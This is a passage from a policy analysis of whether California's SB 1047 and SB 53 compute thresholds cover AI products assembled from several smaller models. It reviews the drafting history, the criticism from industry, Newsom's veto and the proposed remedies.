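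But the chapter applies only to frontier developers, and it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a laboratory that already has a frontier model builds the research assistant, the chapter protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from the smaller models inside it. Safety staff at the company in the example have no such protection, because the company has no frontier model. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law, so it may not help them if the product is dangerous but legal.

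SB 1047's whistleblower clause protected more people. It covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could report an unreasonable risk from any AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model", even if their employer had broken no law. Here too, the employer had to be the developer of a covered model, or one of its contractors or subcontractors, so the clause did not apply to a company that made only smaller models.

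SB 1047 defined critical harm as harm caused or materially enabled by a covered model or derivative. Read strictly, this meant a smaller model could not pose a risk of critical harm on its own. A court would probably have ignored this strict reading, since the clause expressly included smaller models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter avoids the problem by using new definitions.

They did not avoid it in SB 53's provision on voluntary reports about smaller foundation models. The definition that applies there limits critical safety incidents to those that involve a frontier model or a risk from one. The provision therefore makes sense only if "critical safety incident" means an incident that would qualify if the smaller model were a frontier model. Since reporting is voluntary, nobody is likely to ask a court to interpret it.

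The amended RAISE Act has no counterpart to either provision. The new office can consider additional reporting requirements, but the clause limiting the act to frontier models would make it hard to impose those requirements on a company without such models.

SB 1047 might also have affected the research assistant's developer while it was training the models. The bill would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. It did not specify whether separate training runs should be added together. If they were, three runs on the same cluster would have passed 10^26 operations, and the operator would have had to keep records that the attorney general could request. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for computing clusters.

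## What did drafters and critics say about regulating models rather than systems?

Very few drafters or critics of these laws discussed products assembled from several models. The debate was mostly about whether a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, and whether the state should regulate AI where companies develop it or where people use it. Both disputes bear on composite systems, but taking a side in them does not settle whether three medium-sized models joined by software should count as one large one.

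### What drafters said about assembled products

In his open letter of May 2024, Wiener wrote that "all AI application and use-case developers" would avoid SB 1047's requirements, because they do not train the largest models from scratch. The bill's 16 April text already excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from its definition of a developer. The plural suggests that the drafters knew one application might use several models and meant to exempt its maker. They did not define "sourced", which presumably meant obtained from someone else, so the exclusion would not clearly have covered a company that trained all the models in its product.

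The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted the exclusion in June, along with similar ones for cloud platforms and computing clusters, because it worried about loopholes. It asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. The replacement definition covered only people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one extensively, so the bill still didn't apply to application makers.

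The start-up investor Y Combinator complained that courts could apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or a social media feed, which are systems of many programs and models. In his July reply, Wiener pointed to the compute and cost thresholds and wrote that a court would come "not even close" to reading the bill that way. He did not say whether the computing behind a system's separate parts should be added together.

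The bill's history also helps explain why California defines an AI model as a kind of "system", the wording that gives composites their best argument for coverage. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee faced dozens of AI bills with different definitions and wanted one for all of them. It proposed a definition of "artificial intelligence" that combined international definitions of an AI *system* with the phrase "engineered or machine-based system", from a federal standards agency's definition of the same term. By 16 April the drafters had used it to define "artificial intelligence model", and SB 53 later used nearly the same words. The drafters seem to have wanted consistency across bills. Nothing in the committee's explanation suggests that they chose "system" to cover products made of several models.

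### The early performance test

Until June 2024, a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer could also be covered. The April text included any model trained with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Performance meant results on the standard benchmarks for comparing general-purpose models.

The 2024 date mattered because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Since the bill compared models with those trained using 2024 methods, the number of operations needed for coverage would have fallen as training improved. If training had become twice as efficient, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would have matched one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 in 2024, and the bill would have covered it.

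This would have affected the research assistant from the last section, whose developer trained three models with 6 × 10^25 operations each. The performance test still applied only to a model that someone had trained, so it would not easily have covered the whole product. But each of the three models would have been covered once training was about 1.7 times as efficient as in 2024. The assistant would then have been a derivative of covered models, and the company would have had duties for it unless it could show that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities listed in the bill.

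The test was vague. The Senate Judiciary Committee complained about this, asking who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". A more basic problem was that developers may have had nothing to compare their models with. Wiener told Y Combinator in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to estimate both how such a model would have scored and how its own unfinished model would score.

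Wiener removed the test in June, mainly because of its effect on smaller developers, and added the $100 million cost test in its place. MultiState reported that critics worried the original test would gradually cover smaller models as their general abilities caught up. At a town hall covered by Transformer, Wiener said he was not looking to cover "folks who are creating smaller models".

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this a severe weakening. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further," he wrote. He was right about the direction. The April text would have covered smaller models as training methods improved. The June text removed that effect, and as chips became cheaper, a developer could have used more operations before the law applied. He also thought the April text already protected harmless models, because a developer could claim an exemption if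 its model was no more capable than one known to be safe.

From 2027, a state body could have revised SB 1047's operation-count thresholds but not replaced them with a performance test. The bill could then have covered a composite of efficient smaller models only if the state lowered the threshold and each component cost more than $100 million.

### The case against counting operations

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the compute threshold was both too broad and too narrow, since a smaller or weaker model could pose much greater risks than a large one. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition's prediction that such thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". This objection to using size as a measure of danger supports a wider law at least as well as it supports no law, and it doesn't address how to count a product with several models.

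Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and compared them to export controls from the 1990s, which limited sales of supercomputers less powerful than today's phones. The firm cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold each year and predicted that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. At that rate, training compute for the largest models grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly.

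The firm's evidence about start-ups was weaker. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning an already covered model, not to training one from scratch. It also noted that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill's cost test applied to the computing for a single model, and a start-up can spend $100 million across several models without reaching that amount on any of them.

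The committees that backed the bill also had doubts. The Assembly committee thought it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of critical harm. It also thought models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case testing them all would waste the regulator's time. It wanted adjustable thresholds for both reasons.

Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that testing had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. A developer plans its computing before training starts, so it can know whether the law will apply before it has a model to test. Counting operations is also simpler than measuring danger, and the threshold is high enough to exclude nearly every small company.

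He explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's *average* performance is predictably related to its training compute, but its performance on any individual task is less predictable. The harms in these laws depend on individual tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. Training compute is therefore a reasonable signal that a developer should start testing, which is how Wiener justified using it, but falling below the compute threshold does not show that a model is safe.

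A model's training is a worse signal of performance for a system that combines several models, because Wiener described a relationship between one model's training and that same model's performance.

### Newsom's veto and the place of use

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

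Newsom did not mention products made of several models, and he used "model" and "system" almost interchangeably in his message. His objection about use would still matter for such products. If a hospital used the research assistant to decide which patients to treat first, a law based on deployment could apply to the assistant without anyone having to decide whether it contained one model or three.

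Governor Newsom overstated SB 1047's effect on ordinary uses when he wrote in his veto message that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill's duties fell on whoever developed the model, so a shop that used a covered model to answer questions about refunds would have had none.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a fuller argument about use in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or a scam. The text may be the same in both cases, and the danger comes from the link or attachment that someone adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming email. They still considered model testing useful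 as an early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do.

Their argument is convincing for scam emails, where the model itself adds little danger and a good defence exists downstream. It is less convincing for a model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, because no downstream defence against pathogens works as a spam filter does against scam emails. Their example also concerns one model in two settings, not several models in one product. When models are combined, even the capability may belong only to the whole system, so testing each model alone could miss it.

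Supporters of SB 1047 answered that laws about how models are used come too late to prevent catastrophes. Ari Kagan, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told the town hall that mass-casualty attacks were already illegal and that this would not stop a terrorist group with a powerful model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the state could either require developers to build AI safely or let them build it unsafely and then give users rules it could not enforce.

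This reply is a good argument against regulating only use, but a weaker one for exempting a composite, because the company that assembles a dangerous product can also test it before release. Kagan's reasoning supports acting before a catastrophe, which could mean acting when a company finishes a product as well as when it trains a model.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it used the same 10^26-operation threshold regardless of where a model was deployed. He could evidently accept a compute threshold when the duties were much lighter.

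### The California Report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report's main conclusion on scope, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was that "a single threshold metric is inadequate" because different AI systems present different risks.

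The working group cited the European Union's AI Act as a more flexible approach. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models that don't meet the numerical criteria. The working group urged California to make it possible "to change the metrics altogether", not just to update the figures.

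The working group considered training compute the most attractive of the available measures of cost, though best combined with others. It was interested in thresholds based on a model's observed downstream effects but saw practical difficulties, including that a regulator can observe those effects only after release. It also advised that if developers disclosed their models' risks and safeguards, companies further along the supply chain could adjust their own safety practices. Such disclosure would help a company assembling a composite from frontier models, but not one using smaller models whose developers had disclosed nothing.

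The July 2025 version of SB 53 reflected some of this advice and was wider in scope than the final act. It defined a "large developer" as someone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that qualified had to publish a report when it deployed any new foundation model, regardless of how much compute that model used. The company could leave models out of its safety protocol if it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk.

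Under the July version, a laboratory that had trained one very large model and also built the research assistant would have had to report on each of the assistant's three smaller models, but not on the assembled product. That version would not have covered a company with no model above the threshold. The enacted law narrowed the reporting duty to frontier models, so the laboratory does not have to report on any of the three.

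According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a rulemaking power that the legislature later removed would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" from 2027, using model capabilities or money instead of compute. If the attorney general had found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to send the legislature a proposal and could not have regulated them itself.

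The enacted law keeps that concern only as a finding. Finding (n) in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), quoted earlier on smaller companies and later legislation, is the clearest admission by any drafter that the threshold may leave out something dangerous. But the finding is about individual foundation models. The legislature did not mention that a composite could become dangerous even if each model in it were fairly harmless alone.

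### Proposed remedies

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to the EU's figure of 10^25 operations. Each model in the research assistant was trained with six times that many, so all three would be frontier models and their developer would have duties for each. The assistant itself would still not count as a model, and a company could avoid these duties by using smaller components. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers, which Wiener wanted to avoid.

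In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025, policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as businesses. One possible trigger for regulation is a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development. They argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models, and that a rule about one model's training is poorly suited to those risks.

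This approach is appealing for composites because nobody would have to count models. If a company spent enough on AI, a regulator could ask how it manages the risks of everything it builds, including the research assistant. The travel company from the Lawfare article on fine-tuning would probably not be covered, because the test is based on AI spending, not revenue from bookings. A start-up that downloaded three good models and connected them cheaply would also not be covered, however dangerous the result.

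The California Report expressed scepticism about general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its size. SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company's characteristics the main trigger for regulation.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, examined the option of giving downstream developers lighter duties. Someone who modifies a model can increase its capabilities or remove its safeguards, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But downstream developers are numerous and varied, so regulating all of them directly could be impractical and discourage useful work. Williams and her co-authors expected governments would have to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification.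 They thought direct duties on downstream developers might also be justified where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Duties on original developers would do little to regulate a composite of smaller models, because the law does not cover those developers either. Direct duties on downstream developers could cover a company that combined downloaded models, if the law counted combining them as a modification. They would not cover the research assistant's developer, which trained its own models and so is not downstream of anyone. A law aimed at composites would have to put duties on whoever assembles the product, whether or not that company also made the models.

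Legislators could add a rule for companies that modify models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047 briefly contained a similar rule with a 25 percent threshold. In the earlier example, company B added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that company A had trained with 8 × 10^25. That is 37.5 percent of the original compute, so an American version of the European rule could make B responsible for the whole model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which may now have no frontier developer.

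The Commission tells companies that cannot find out or estimate how much computing went into the original model to use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. A third of California's threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. B would fall just short of that, so it might be better off not knowing how much computing A had used. A rule like this would need to require companies to make a reasonable effort to find out.

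The one-third rule would not address the research assistant, because connecting finished models with ordinary software uses no training compute. It would instead clarify who is responsible for a fine-tuned model.

Newsom's veto message suggests regulating particular uses. This approach would cover a composite deployed in a listed setting, such as a hospital or a power station, but not the same product on a criminal's computer, which is the case that most worried SB 1047's supporters.

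Only regulation by company or by use would apply to a composite system as a whole without further drafting, and both would miss the cheap, privately run system that an attacker might prefer. A legislature could write a performance test for complete products, but it would face the same difficulties as the 2024 test, and also the problem that a product's abilities change whenever its developer adds a tool.

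### California's yearly review of its definitions

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department must repeat the review every year. It took public comments until the end of May 2026 through an online form with questions on each definition, and planned information sessions on how to comment. The state's register of agency reports listed no report as of August.

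The department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether people can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply to them
- how complicated it is to work out who and what the law covers
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

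The last three closely follow the California Report, which compared thresholds by when a developer can determine the result, how easily the developer can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does better on these three than most of the alternatives. None of the five directly covers how well a threshold identifies dangerous models, although the department must also consider recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

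| Test | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders verify it? | Would it reach the research assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's training compute | Usually | Fairly | Only roughly, without the developer's records | No |
| Performance equal to a 2024 model | Only as a forecast | No | Yes, once they have access to the model | Its components, if they are good enough |
| The company's AI spending | Yes, if based on the previous year | Fairly | Partly, from published accounts | Yes, if the company spends enough |
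| A third of the original's compute | Only if the original figure is known | Yes, with that figure | Often not | No |
| Place of deployment | Often not | Depends on the list of uses | Often | Yes, in a listed setting |

The first of the five criteria includes aligning with any definition adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or another bill that defines a frontier model, and SB 53 survived, the department would have to start from the federal definition. The EU's threshold is foreign law and not strictly an international standard, but the department can hardly ignore it, since the legislature's committees used it for comparison.

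The review is poorly suited to dealing with composites. The department is not asked to reconsider the definitions of "artificial intelligence model" or "foundation model", where the confusion between models and systems lies. The definition of a frontier model it recommends must apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Adding up the computing behind all of a product's models would also fit poorly with the last three criteria.

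It is better suited to the question of whose computing counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. The statute requires the department to define frontier developers to cover those "who are themselves at the frontier". That phrase supports counting only a company's own computing, since the hobbyist in the earlier example is not at the frontier. Adding one sentence to the definition of a frontier developer could settle this.

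The legislature would still have to adopt any change, and an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028.
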